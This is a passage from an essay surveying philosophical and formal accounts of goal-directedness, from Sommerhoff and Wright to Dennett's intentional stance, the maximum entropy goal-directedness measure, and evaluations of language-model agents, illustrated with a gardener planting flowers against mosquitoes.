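If she plants loosestrife after wet winters and lavender after dry ones, her planting is directively correlated with the soil, with respect to a decline in mosquitoes. *A Sharper Image* (Stern, 2020) quotes a later formulation in which Sommerhoff expressed the matching as an equation, *f*(*a*, *e*) = 0, that must hold for the goal to be reached. Here *a* could be 1 for loosestrife and 0 for lavender, and *e* could be 1 for wet soil and 0 for dry, giving the equation *a* − *e* = 0. Sommerhoff added that random combinations of *a* and *e* must be possible, which is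 the orthogonality condition again, and that the results of such processes are improbable beforehand. If the gardener chose her plants by tossing a coin, the chance of matching the soil six years in a row would be 1 in 64.

However, if she planted loosestrife every spring out of habit, and every winter happened to be wet, she would get the same results without any directive correlation, because a dry winter would not have changed what she planted. The observer therefore needs to see both wet and dry winters, not just a run of matches.

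The winter's rainfall is also a confounder, so a researcher studying how loosestrife affects mosquitoes would assign the plants at random. Random assignment would remove the correlation that Sommerhoff took to be the mark of a goal.

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, treated Sommerhoff's scheme as equivalent to his own account of regulation, in which a regulator responds to disturbances so as to keep an outcome within acceptable limits. He proved that if no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, a regulator with *c* possible responses to *r* disturbances can't reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. With nine disturbances and three responses, there will be at least three outcomes. A gardener who has only loosestrife, and faces both wet and dry winters, will have some summers with a decline and some without. Since her response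 never varies, she is not pursuing a decline by Sommerhoff's definition, however much she wants one. This result is awkward for the definition, because a person with only one option can still have an aim.

The definition does have a practical advantage when effects are late, because part of the pattern is visible at *t*₁. *Final models* (2023) gives the example of a house whose warmth depends on both the weather and the heating, neither of which affects the other. But if someone controls the heating in order to be warm, it will be on only when the weather is bad, and an observer can measure that dependence. Seeing the heating on during a sunny day would count against the explanation. Likewise, the observer in the gardener example could find, over several springs, that the gardener matches her plants to the soil, without staying for any of the summers.

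### Goals the system does not reach

The obvious problem with defining goals by results is that agents often fail, and delay can cause the failure. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light but overshoots, corrects too strongly, overshoots further the other way and finally misses. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouth.

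Late feedback can produce such swings in a system that would otherwise work well. Suppose someone corrects the temperature of a shower by 1.2 times the error she feels. If the water starts 10 degrees too cold and she feels each change before making the next, it will be 2 degrees too hot after one adjustment, 0.4 degrees too cold after two, and soon about right. If what she feels is always one adjustment out of date, the water goes from 10 degrees too cold to 2 too hot, and then to 14 too hot, because her second adjustment still responds to the original cold. It is then 11.6 too hot, 5.2 too cold and 19.1 too cold, and the swings keep growing. She wants the same temperature and follows the same rule in both cases, but she reaches it only when the feedback is prompt.

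Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, a reply to Rosenblueth and colleagues, objected that people can seek things that don't exist. Someone looking for the fountain of youth has a goal, but she can't reach a definite relation to a fountain that doesn't exist. Israel Scheffler added that when a system fails, its behaviour usually fits many goals. In his example, which Tugby retells, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. It seems obvious that the cat is after a mouse, but if only actual behaviour and its results count, nothing shows that it isn't waiting for a bird.

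Results can also point to the wrong goal. Rogers, in *Goal-directedness*, considers a chess player who tries to win but faces much better opponents. If she wins 20 games in 100, draws 10 and loses 70, then losing is the outcome she reaches most reliably, from many positions and by many routes. If we judged her goal by outcomes alone, we would conclude that she is trying to lose. Rogers gives a similar example of a wasp that drowns in a trap baited with sugar water. The goal of ending up in the trap fits what the wasp did better than the goal of collecting sugar, although wasps presumably don't want to drown.

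### Counting tendencies instead of successes

A defender of the view can reply that having a goal depends on the system's tendency to reach the outcome, which it may have even when it fails. If a mouse had appeared, Scheffler's cat would have chased it. The chess player would win more often against weaker opponents, whereas someone trying to lose would lose to them too. She also won 20 games, far more than she would have won against the same opponents by moving at random, so her play makes winning more likely.

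This reply seems right, and it removes the most serious part of the chess problem. It helps less with goals that nobody could reach. An inventor may work for years on a perpetual-motion machine, but she would not succeed even in the most favourable circumstances.

It is also difficult to specify which circumstances matter. Perhaps if a mouse had appeared, a dog would have barked and the cat would have fled. Ruling out all interference makes the condition too easy to meet, since almost anything will reach almost any outcome that nothing prevents. It would be circular to rule out only the circumstances that would stop the cat from getting what it is after. Tugby points out that philosophers had the same trouble with properties such as fragility. A fragile glass would break if someone dropped it, unless it was in bubble wrap, and nobody has found a way to list the exceptions that is both complete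 and non-trivial. One response he explores is to accept that being directed at a goal is a real property of some systems, distinct from the pattern in their results, which it explains. That may be correct, but it gives up on defining goals by results alone.

Rogers instead suggests describing an agent's goal together with its limits, such as how many positions a chess program can examine per move. A weak player's losses then fit the hypothesis that she wants to win but can't see far ahead. This is close to asking which goal best predicts what she does, and the answer now depends partly on what goes on inside her.

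### Several outcomes reached at once

A further problem is that a system that reaches one outcome usually reaches others with it. In the gardener's table, the flowers thrive in exactly the cases where the mosquitoes later decline. Her planting is therefore directly correlated with the soil with respect to flowers in June, well-fed bees in July, dragonfly larvae in autumn and fewer mosquitoes the next summer. Under Sommerhoff's definition, if any of these outcomes is her goal, all of them are.

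An observer can sometimes separate such outcomes by intervening. The philosopher Larry Wright used the example of plankton that move up and down in the water over a day. This keeps the light around them roughly constant and, in Wright's account, keeps their oxygen supply constant too. Experiments with artificial lights can show which of these the plankton follow. If they move with the lamp when the oxygen stays the same, constant light is the goal and the steady oxygen supply is a side benefit. Okasha notes that Wright's biology was not quite right and that the benefit is more likely to be escape from predators, but this doesn't affect the method.

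It is harder to tell which of two outcomes is the goal when one leads to the other after a long delay. To test whether the gardener wants more dragonfly larvae or fewer mosquitoes, someone would have to arrange a year in which both flourish, perhaps by introducing a kind of mosquito that the larvae can't catch. The gardener could not respond until the mosquitoes appeared, the following summer at the earliest. An observer who left before then would get no result, even from a perfectly designed experiment.

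### Wright's repair

Wright's own account, in *Teleological Explanations* (1976), keeps the emphasis on results but adds a condition about why the behaviour occurs. An agent does *B* for the sake of *G* if:

1. *B* tends to bring about *G*; and
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

The second condition excludes many side effects. The gardener who plants for the colour also gets dragonflies, and her planting tends to reduce mosquitoes. This effect has nothing to do with why she plants, so it is not her goal. The condition also allows for failure, since a chess player who loses can still have chosen a move because moves of that kind tend to win.

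The word "because" needs explaining, since next summer's decline can't cause this spring's planting. For creatures that don't plan ahead, the natural reading is that behaviour of the same kind brought about *G* in the past, and that this helps explain why it occurs now. A young squirrel that stores nuts in its first autumn has never seen a winter. It stores them because its ancestors did so and survived, while those that stored too little left fewer descendants.

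This limits which late effects can be goals. If *B* takes a time *D* to produce *G*, an instance of *B* can influence present behaviour through its result only if it happened more than *D* ago. Suppose the gardener first plants the flowers in the spring of year 1, knowing nothing about dragonflies. The mosquitoes decline in the summer of year 2, after she has planted again, so her planting in year 3 is the first that could occur because an earlier one reduced mosquitoes. Even then, the decline must have affected what she did, so she would have to connect it with flowers she planted more than a year before, or at least be more inclined to plant because of it.

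The past instances need not be her own. A neighbour may have told her that flowers worked, or she may have read about the loosestrife ponds. But someone must have been the first person to plant flowers against mosquitoes, and no earlier planting could have influenced her. She could have worked out that it would succeed from what she knew about bees and dragonflies. One can stretch Wright's second condition to cover her by saying that the tendency influenced her through her knowledge of it, but a false belief would have influenced her just as well. If she had planted garlic because she wrongly thought the smell drove mosquitoes away, she would still have been trying to get rid of them, although planting garlic had no tendency to do so. In cases like this, her beliefs explain why she acted, and the record of results adds little to the explanation.

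Wright's account also doesn't always separate the steps that lead to a late outcome. Okasha considers a behaviour that leads to a goal, which in turn leads to a further consequence that helps the animal survive. If natural selection favours the behaviour because of the consequence, it also favours it because of the goal, since the goal brings about the consequence. By the same reasoning, if the gardener keeps planting because planting reduces mosquitoes, she also keeps planting because it produces dragonfly larvae. Wright's conditions can exclude the neighbour's honey, which isn't part of this sequence, but they give no reason to pick fewer mosquitoes over larvae as her goal.

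### When the window closes first

An observer who leaves in autumn and considers only results will tend to mistake an early result for the goal, and using the moment when the agent stops to identify its goal makes this worse. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that a goal-directed process ends when it reaches its goal. Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* also requires an appropriate ending, though it allows an agent to give up. But the gardener puts down her spade when the last flower is in the ground, and a bird stops building when the nest is finished, weeks before any chicks leave it. An observer who looks only at what the bird achieves before stopping would conclude that it wanted a nest. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, argue that in such cases the animal must work to an internal standard, because the outcome that matters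 comes too late to guide the building. A nest that doesn't meet that standard can therefore be a mistake even before it fails.

On Braithwaite's version of the view, an observer can explain behaviour by its goal without waiting for the result. He called the set of circumstances in which a type of behaviour leads to a given goal its *variancy*, and held that people often learn this set from similar behaviour in the past. An observer who has watched many nests from start to finish knows roughly which conditions allow chicks to fledge. If this year's conditions are among them, the observer can expect chicks and explain the nest-building by that result. This works well for birds, because there are many to observe, but badly for a gardener doing something that nobody has recorded before.

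If Wright is correct, an observer with limited time may learn more from the years before the planting than from the months after it. The effects of earlier plantings can be part of the reason she plants flowers this spring, but their effect on next summer's mosquitoes can't. It would help to know how long she has been planting, whether mosquitoes declined after she started, and whether she planted more once they had.

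## The view that a goal is what best predicts behaviour

The second view defines a goal by how well it predicts behaviour, so on this view an agent's choices are the evidence that matters. When a gardener plants flowers to reduce mosquitoes for the first time, an observer has no earlier results to study, and the result she wants is fifteen months away. But she has already bought some flowers and not others, and planted them beside the pond rather than under the kitchen window.

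### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and explained it in *True Believers* (1981) by comparing three ways to predict what something will do. A cook who expects a pot to burn on a hot stove relies on physics. Someone who expects an alarm clock to ring at seven relies on its design, and need not know whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The third way, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

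Dennett holds that goals are real, not just a useful fiction. In his view, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in many cases really does have beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this holds for any such system "whatever its innards".

A goal has to improve on the predictions an observer could make without it. This requirement answers the objection that the strategy works on everything. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that this predicts nothing we did not already know, since we knew the lectern would stay put and made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

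The improvement in prediction can be modest. An observer who assumes that a chess player wants to win can rarely predict her exact move, but Dennett points out that the assumption usually narrows the likely moves to about half a dozen. If 30 moves are legal and she is equally likely to make any of six, the observer's chance of guessing right rises from one in 30 to one in six. On this view, a weak player who loses 70 games in 100 can still have the goal of winning, because her moves are mostly ones that someone trying to win would consider, and someone trying to lose would have chosen others.

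The observer can make this judgement before the game ends, because it depends on the player's choices and not on the result. Likewise, to judge whether the planting in the garden fits a goal, the observer needs to know the probable effects of each available action, but not how the planting turned out.

### Efficient actions and their side effects

People seem to apply a simple version of this strategy from infancy. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (Gergely and Csibra, 2003) proposes that one-year-olds relate an action to an end state and to the constraints of the situation, without thinking about anyone's mind. It proposes that they take an end state to explain an action if and only if the action is the most justifiable way to reach it in the circumstances, which in practice usually means the most efficient way.

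*Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) describes an experiment in which infants repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. The infants looked longer when the small circle jumped as before than when it took a new, straight path. Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, so these infants probably expected the circle to take the shortest route.

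Those infants had already seen the circle arrive. In *Inferring the Outcome of an Ongoing Novel Action at 13 Months*, Southgate and Csibra tested whether infants could infer an outcome they had never seen. They showed each of 32 infants a single film in which a large blue ball followed a small red one for 20 seconds. For half the infants, the film included barriers with gaps that only the red ball could fit through, so the blue ball had to go round. For the others, the balls moved in the same way without barriers, so the detours were pointless. The red ball then stopped, and the blue ball stopped either next to it or somewhere else.

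| What the infants saw | Average looking time when the blue ball stopped next to the red one | Average looking time when it stopped elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers that made the detours necessary | 8.4 seconds | 14.9 seconds |
| The same movements without barriers | 12.6 seconds | 10.1 seconds |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. Infants apparently expected the blue ball to catch the red one, but only if it had been chasing efficiently. With eight infants in each group, the result needs support from other studies. Infants may also have judged the chase only after seeing how it ended, though they would have had to remember both balls' movements in some detail.

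Finding the goal of an action is hard because so many goals can fit. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, give the example of someone pouring water from a bottle into a cup, who might want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water. Requiring that the action be an efficient way to achieve the goal shortens the list, but it doesn't exclude side effects. Butterfill points out in *Mindreading & Joint Action* that many actions are efficient ways to produce effects that nobody intended. Planting flowers beside the pond may be the most efficient way available to fill the neighbour's hives with honey, which would then count as a goal under this requirement even if the gardener had never thought of it.

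More details of an action can help distinguish its goal from a side effect. Csibra and Gergely mention someone running for a bus, who will also sweat. If she wanted only to sweat, she could run in any direction and at any time. Wanting to catch the bus explains why she is running towards the stop and why now. But this works only when pursuing the side effect would lead to different choices from pursuing the goal.

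Butterfill raises two other difficulties. An agent may use more energy to make success more certain, as the gardener does if she plants twice as many flowers as she probably needs. The observer may also misjudge what is efficient for the agent. Someone who has never heard of the dragonflies would think flowers an absurd way to get rid of mosquitoes, and would reject the correct goal. Butterfill suggests replacing the rule with the question of whether the planning mechanism that controls the action would have chosen it if given the task of producing this outcome. This allows for trade-offs, and it works well when the observer plans much as the agent does, but side effects remain a problem.

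### Working backwards from choices to goals

Inverse planning makes the comparison between goals explicit. The observer lists the possible goals, works out how likely someone with each goal would be to make the choices observed, and combines this with how plausible each goal was beforehand:

P(goal | choices) ∝ P(goal) × P(choices | goal)

Suppose the gardener could plant by the pond, by the squash bed or under the kitchen window. She could buy either showy flowers that offer insects little nectar or plain ones that offer plenty. She puts plain flowers by the pond. In the invented figures below, the two choices are independent once the goal is known.

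| Possible goal | Probability beforehand | Chance of choosing the pond | Chance of choosing plain flowers | Probability after both choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 70% | 15% | 20% | 19% |
| Bees for the squash | 20% | 10% | 90% | 16% |
| Fewer mosquitoes | 10% | 80% | 90% | 65% |

The goal that was least plausible at first is now the most probable, more than a year before anyone could count the mosquitoes. Neither choice alone would have been enough, because plain flowers fit the squash goal equally well, and an observer who had seen only that she chose the pond should still have favoured the colour goal.

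The method can fail if the observer's list leaves out the agent's goal, because a goal that isn't on the list can't gain any probability. It can also fail if the observer doesn't know what an action will cause. Someone who doesn't know what the flowers do to mosquitoes has no reason to expect a person who hates mosquitoes to choose the pond.

Computer scientists have developed a closely related method, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an agent's behaviour what rewards it is pursuing. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that its classical form assumed the agent always acts optimally, while later forms allow for some randomness. They also cite a proof that experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions, including that the observer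 can design new situations and watch what the agent does in them.

Beliefs complicate this further because they affect choices as much as goals do. Someone who walks past the nearest restaurant may dislike the food or may think the place is closed. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that represents preferences and beliefs separately. An agent's stable preferences produce a desire for some kind of place. That desire and the agent's beliefs about what is open determine its destination, and the agent takes a nearly shortest path there. A neural network then learns to infer the preferences and beliefs from the paths.

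### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Inverse planning finds the goal on a list that best fits the behaviour, but even that goal may fit badly. For example, some goal on the list will best fit the motion of a falling leaf. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random choice does, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

In the main example, a mouse is in the middle of a grid, and cheese is equally likely to be to its left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves left or right. The causal model has three variables: the position of the cheese (*S*), the mouse's move (*D*) and whether it gets the cheese (*T*). *S* affects *D*, and both affect *T*. The hypothesis is that *D* is a decision that serves a utility function *U*, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

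To test this, the observer needs to know how a mouse that wants cheese would behave. Such a mouse may still make mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues consider each level of average utility it could achieve, from −1 to 1. For each level, they take the policy, or rule for choosing moves, that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. They measure randomness by entropy, which is highest when all options are equally likely.

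For example, a mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time has an average utility of 0.6. It could do this by always succeeding when the cheese is on the left and 60% of the time when it is on the right, but the success rate doesn't require the two sides to differ. Under the policy with the highest entropy for that success rate, the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time on both sides.

When there is a single decision, these policies all have the same form:

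π(*d* | *s*) = exp(β × E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(β × E[*U* | *d*′, *s*]), summing over all the available actions *d*′.

Here E[*U* | *d*, *s*] is the average utility of action *d* in situation *s*, and β measures how strongly utility influences choice. When β is zero, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows, the mouse chooses the better action more reliably. If β is negative, the mouse tends to avoid the cheese.

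MEG is the score of whichever of these policies best predicts what the agent actually does:

MEG = max over π′ of E[Σ (log π′(*D* | what the agent observes) − log(1/*n*))]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, *n* is the number of options at each, and E is the average over the agent's actual behaviour. The second logarithm is the score for guessing at random, so subtracting it leaves only the improvement due to the goal.

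For a mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the best β is log 2, because 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the average score for this policy is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its average score is 0 and its MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

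These numbers are easier to interpret as evidence. Suppose an observer compares the best policy, specified in advance, with random movement. Each move multiplies the odds in favour of the policy by some factor, and MEG is the average logarithm of that factor.

| Chance that the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG | Typical odds against random movement after ten moves |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 |
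| 60% | 0.02 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 7 to 1 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 40 to 1 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1,024 to 1 |

A mouse that goes to the cheese 20% of the time also scores 0.19, because avoiding the cheese 80% of the time is no more likely to be an accident than finding it 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such agents a negative score instead. If the observer doesn't know what the agent might want, they can take the highest MEG score over every utility function that depends on a chosen outcome.

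The estimated MEG becomes reliable only as observations accumulate. After a single move, some policy in the set predicts that move perfectly, so the estimate is 0.69 even for a mouse that moves at random.

The gardener who chooses between loosestrife and lavender faces the same kind of decision as the mouse. Let *S* be whether the soil is wet or dry, *D* what she plants and *T* whether mosquitoes decline the next summer. If wet and dry winters are equally common and she matches the plant to the soil in 80% of springs, her MEG for a decline is 0.19 per spring. The observer can estimate this without seeing the summers, because the formula uses the average effect each planting would have, not the actual outcome.

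Her MEG would be zero if she planted loosestrife every year, or if loosestrife was all she could buy. A MEG of zero implies only that her planting gives no evidence of a goal. This is easier to accept than Sommerhoff's definition, which implied that a person with only one option has no goal.

### Tests in a simulated world

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and gets 10 points for being in the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between these corners. The agent loses 10 points on each cliff square and 1 point on every other square. On 30% of moves, wind pushes the agent one square up, towards the cliff.

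The researchers calculated MEG both for the game's own points and for the best utility function that a small neural network could find. They first varied how often the agent moved at random instead of taking the best action. Then, using agents that always took the best action, they made the task easier by adding goal squares.

| The agent's behaviour | MEG for the game's points | MEG for the fitted utility function |
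|---|---|---|
| Random 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random 30% of the time | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| Random 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| Always best, one goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Always best, two goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Always best, three goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Always best, four goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As expected, MEG fell as behaviour became more random. It also tended to fall as the task became easier, because more policies do well at an easy task by accident, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is trying. MEG didn't drop in this way with the fitted utility function, because that function was narrower than the real one. The agent headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its route better. An observer who doesn't know the goal may therefore attribute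 one that is too specific.

In the first row, an agent that pursued the game's points 90% of the time scored only 2.4 for that goal, but 26.1 for a made-up utility function. This is probably because the policies in MEG make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this agent was as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. An agent can therefore score poorly for the goal it really has if its mistakes don't follow the pattern MEG assumes.

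### Outcomes the agent can't affect, and outcomes nobody considers

MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG is always zero for an outcome the agent can't affect. If nothing the mouse does changes its chance of getting cheese, every policy has the same average utility. The highest-entropy policy with that utility is to choose at random, so attributing the goal to the mouse predicts its behaviour no better than assuming it chooses at random.

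This seems right for agents that know what they can affect. But the gardener who plants garlic in the mistaken belief that it repels mosquitoes also gets a MEG of zero for reducing their numbers, however carefully she surrounds the pond with it. Dennett's strategy does better here because it predicts her behaviour from her beliefs. An observer could get a positive score by calculating MEG in a model of the world as she imagines it, where garlic works, but would have to infer both her beliefs and her goal from the same behaviour.

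Because of the proof, the date of an outcome also matters. Planting flowers this spring has no effect on the mosquitoes in September, so the gardener's MEG for September's mosquitoes is zero. This means only that there is no evidence of her trying to reduce them by September, but an observer whose causal model stops in September might conclude that she isn't trying to reduce mosquitoes at all.

To find evidence of the later goal, the observer must add next July's mosquitoes to the model. This is why MacDermott and colleagues warn about outcomes that nobody measures. Someone must have thought of July's mosquitoes as a possible goal and must know how planting affects them, though the observer doesn't need to see this particular garden in July. Sometimes the observer can use a mediator instead, such as the autumn's dragonfly larvae.

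Watching the gardener isn't enough to gain that knowledge. MEG depends on what other policies would have led to, so MacDermott and colleagues say one can't compute it purely from observational data. For a slow effect, the necessary experiments take at least as long as the effect does, but other people may have done them already. An observer who has read about the loosestrife ponds can judge the gardener's aim in spring, though it may still puzzle other observers the following summer.

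Considering too many outcomes can instead make the score uninformative. If the observer allows utility functions over the agent's own actions, every agent that acts without randomness gets the maximum score, because a utility function that rewards exactly the actions it took predicts them perfectly. The gardener, for example, would count as planting flowers for the sake of planting them. A high score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which outcomes the observer considered.

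### Whether the goal is in the agent or in the model

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a measure such as MEG shows only how well a formal model fits the system it describes, and they support this with variations on the mouse example.

In one of them, there is no cheese. All strategies are then equally good, so random wandering is indistinguishable from looking for cheese, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that, by this definition, any agent is goal-directed towards anything it can't affect. They acknowledge in a footnote that MEG is zero in this case, but reply that zero is also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. The behaviours are equal only in that none of them provides any evidence of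 that goal. An observer who treats MEG as evidence would rightly leave open whether the mouse's goal is to get cheese, since its moves make no difference to whether it gets any.

The example does show a gap in MEG, the same one as the garlic example. If the mouse searched every corner once and never returned to an empty one, it would be reasonable to think it was looking for food. Assuming that it wants cheese and doesn't know there is none would predict its route well. MEG doesn't capture this if the observer uses a model of the actual grid.

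A stone can't move, so it has only one option and scores zero. If the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it goes, it also scores zero for the goal of ending up there. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this second score depends on how one describes the case, since two routes to the same end could count as different outcomes. They are right, but an observer who cares about the route can include it in the model, and is then asking about a different goal.

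Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. They ask whether a mouse wants this cheese or any cheese, and whether wanting cheese tomorrow is still wanting cheese. If two descriptions predict the same choices, MEG gives them the same score. The observer can sometimes distinguish them by offering a new choice, such as a small piece now or a large piece tomorrow.

Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that respond to each other's moves. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which creates a loop that an ordinary causal graph doesn't allow. The available methods for handling such loops quickly become too slow as the number of options grows. This is a serious practical limit on MEG, but it doesn't show that what MEG measures depends on the observer.

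Dennett had already considered the general charge by imagining Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, and asking whether we would lack beliefs from their point of view. He answers that the Martians would be missing something real. A stockbroker could order the same shares with countless different finger movements and words, with the same effect on the market. Someone who tracks only the particles won't notice what those orders have in common. Dennett says an observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

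The same reply works for MEG. Once the observer has chosen the variables, the score depends on how the agent behaves and what its actions lead to, so two observers who choose the same variables and know the same facts will get the same number. A measure that depends on a model can still be right or wrong about the world, though Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score means little unless its assumptions are stated with it. They also accept that such measures can be useful in suitable settings. Dennett accepts that when two goals predict equally well, there may be no fact about which one the agent has, but there is still a fact about whether they predict equally well.

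### Measures from 2025 and 2026

A different complaint about MEG is that it mixes up trying with ability. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may want it less than the perfect mouse does, or may have a worse sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing an agent with the best it could do given its own capabilities:

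goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its capabilities allow − random performance)

Suppose a weak chess player wins 20 games in 100, a random player would win none, and someone with her skills who tried as hard as possible would win 25. Her score is 20/25, or 0.8, although she loses most of her games.

Everitt and colleagues applied this to eight language models available in spring 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using slightly inaccurate measurements that it could repeat. They first tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block, then calculated how tall its towers should be if it measured as well as it could. Most models fell short, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task. The method doesn't depend on those models, which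 are now old. But the observer must already know the goal, so they can use the method to measure how fully the gardener pursues a decline in mosquitoes, but not to determine whether she is pursuing one.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a broader test that Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophical writing on intent. The test rates an AI system on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. To rate purpose, for example, it checks whether the system keeps to a stable goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. The ratings describe how the system pursues goals in general, and an observer could use them alongside a measure tied to a particular outcome.

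To account for false beliefs, Arghal and colleagues had a language model navigate simulated grids and trained a separate network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, a rough map of where the model represented itself and the goal as being. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Those moves may come from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a lack of effort.

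That figure is less striking than it seems because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal on an open grid, so even a random move has a fair chance of being right on some map. Altering the internal activity in one layer at a time also failed to change the model's moves, so it is uncertain how far the map guides them. Rajcic and Søgaard had less success when they examined networks' weights instead. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but a classifier could not identify from a network's weights which task it had learned.

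Even a goal that predicts behaviour well may stop doing so when circumstances change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works in its usual patients. An observer knows the AI's goal and has seen all its choices and their results. The AI then meets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues show that two causal models fit everything the observer has seen but imply different treatments for these patients. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the AI might consider the second treatment better by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4.

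They also prove exactly when past behaviour is enough to rule out a choice in new conditions of this kind. It is more likely to be enough when the new conditions were already common in the old data. In the medical example, the data rule out neither treatment, and watching the AI treat more of its usual patients would not help. The observer would have to see what the AI does when someone changes the situation.

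## The view that a goal is what the agent would adjust to

In the medical example, an observer could not tell how the AI would treat new patients by watching it treat its usual ones. The observer had to see how it responded when someone changed the situation. On the third view of goals, such responses make an outcome a goal. An outcome is the agent's goal if the agent would act differently once the outcome was certain to happen anyway, was worthless to it, or no longer followed from the action.

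An observer could test whether the gardener plants flowers to reduce mosquitoes by telling her one of three things before she starts: the council will drain the pools where mosquitoes breed, so there will be few next summer whatever she does; her employer is sending her abroad over the winter, so next summer's mosquitoes will bother someone else; or a new kind of mosquito has arrived that dragonfly larvae can't catch. In each case, she would still plant if she wanted the colour this summer, but would have no reason to if she only wanted fewer mosquitoes.

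### Holding an outcome fixed

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives an early formal version of the idea. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if she would have acted differently if her action had made no difference to whether the outcome occurred.

This view distinguishes two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. If he were certain to die anyway, someone would still need to pull the lever to save the five, so whoever pulls it does not intend his death. In the second version, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. If the trolley were certain to hit him and stop no matter what anyone did, nobody would need to pull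 the lever, so whoever pulls it does intend the trolley to hit him. People typically find pulling the lever less acceptable in the second version.

*The Reasons that Agents Act*, by Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, refines the definition. An agent intends to cause an outcome with one action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose he values the money at 100, the garage at 60, and his guilt about the car at −5.

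| What is certain to happen anyway | Value to Bob of starting the fire | Value to Bob of not starting it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | 0 |
| He gets the insurance money | 35 | 100 |
| Alice's car is destroyed | 35 | −5 |

If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would rather not set fire to the garage, so he intends to collect the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still prefer to start the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

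To state this exactly, let π be the agent's policy and π̂ another policy it could have followed. Let *U* be its utility, *O* the variable whose outcome is in question, and *e* the circumstances, such as the weather, that the model treats as given. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of *O* in *e* if there is a set of variables *Y* that includes *O*, and a set of circumstances *w* that includes *e*, such that

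E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π̂, with *Y* held in *w* at the values it would take under π]

and no smaller *Y* or *w* would do. (In the full definition, each variable in *Y* can have its own *w*.) The left side is what the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if it got the outcomes in *Y* for free.

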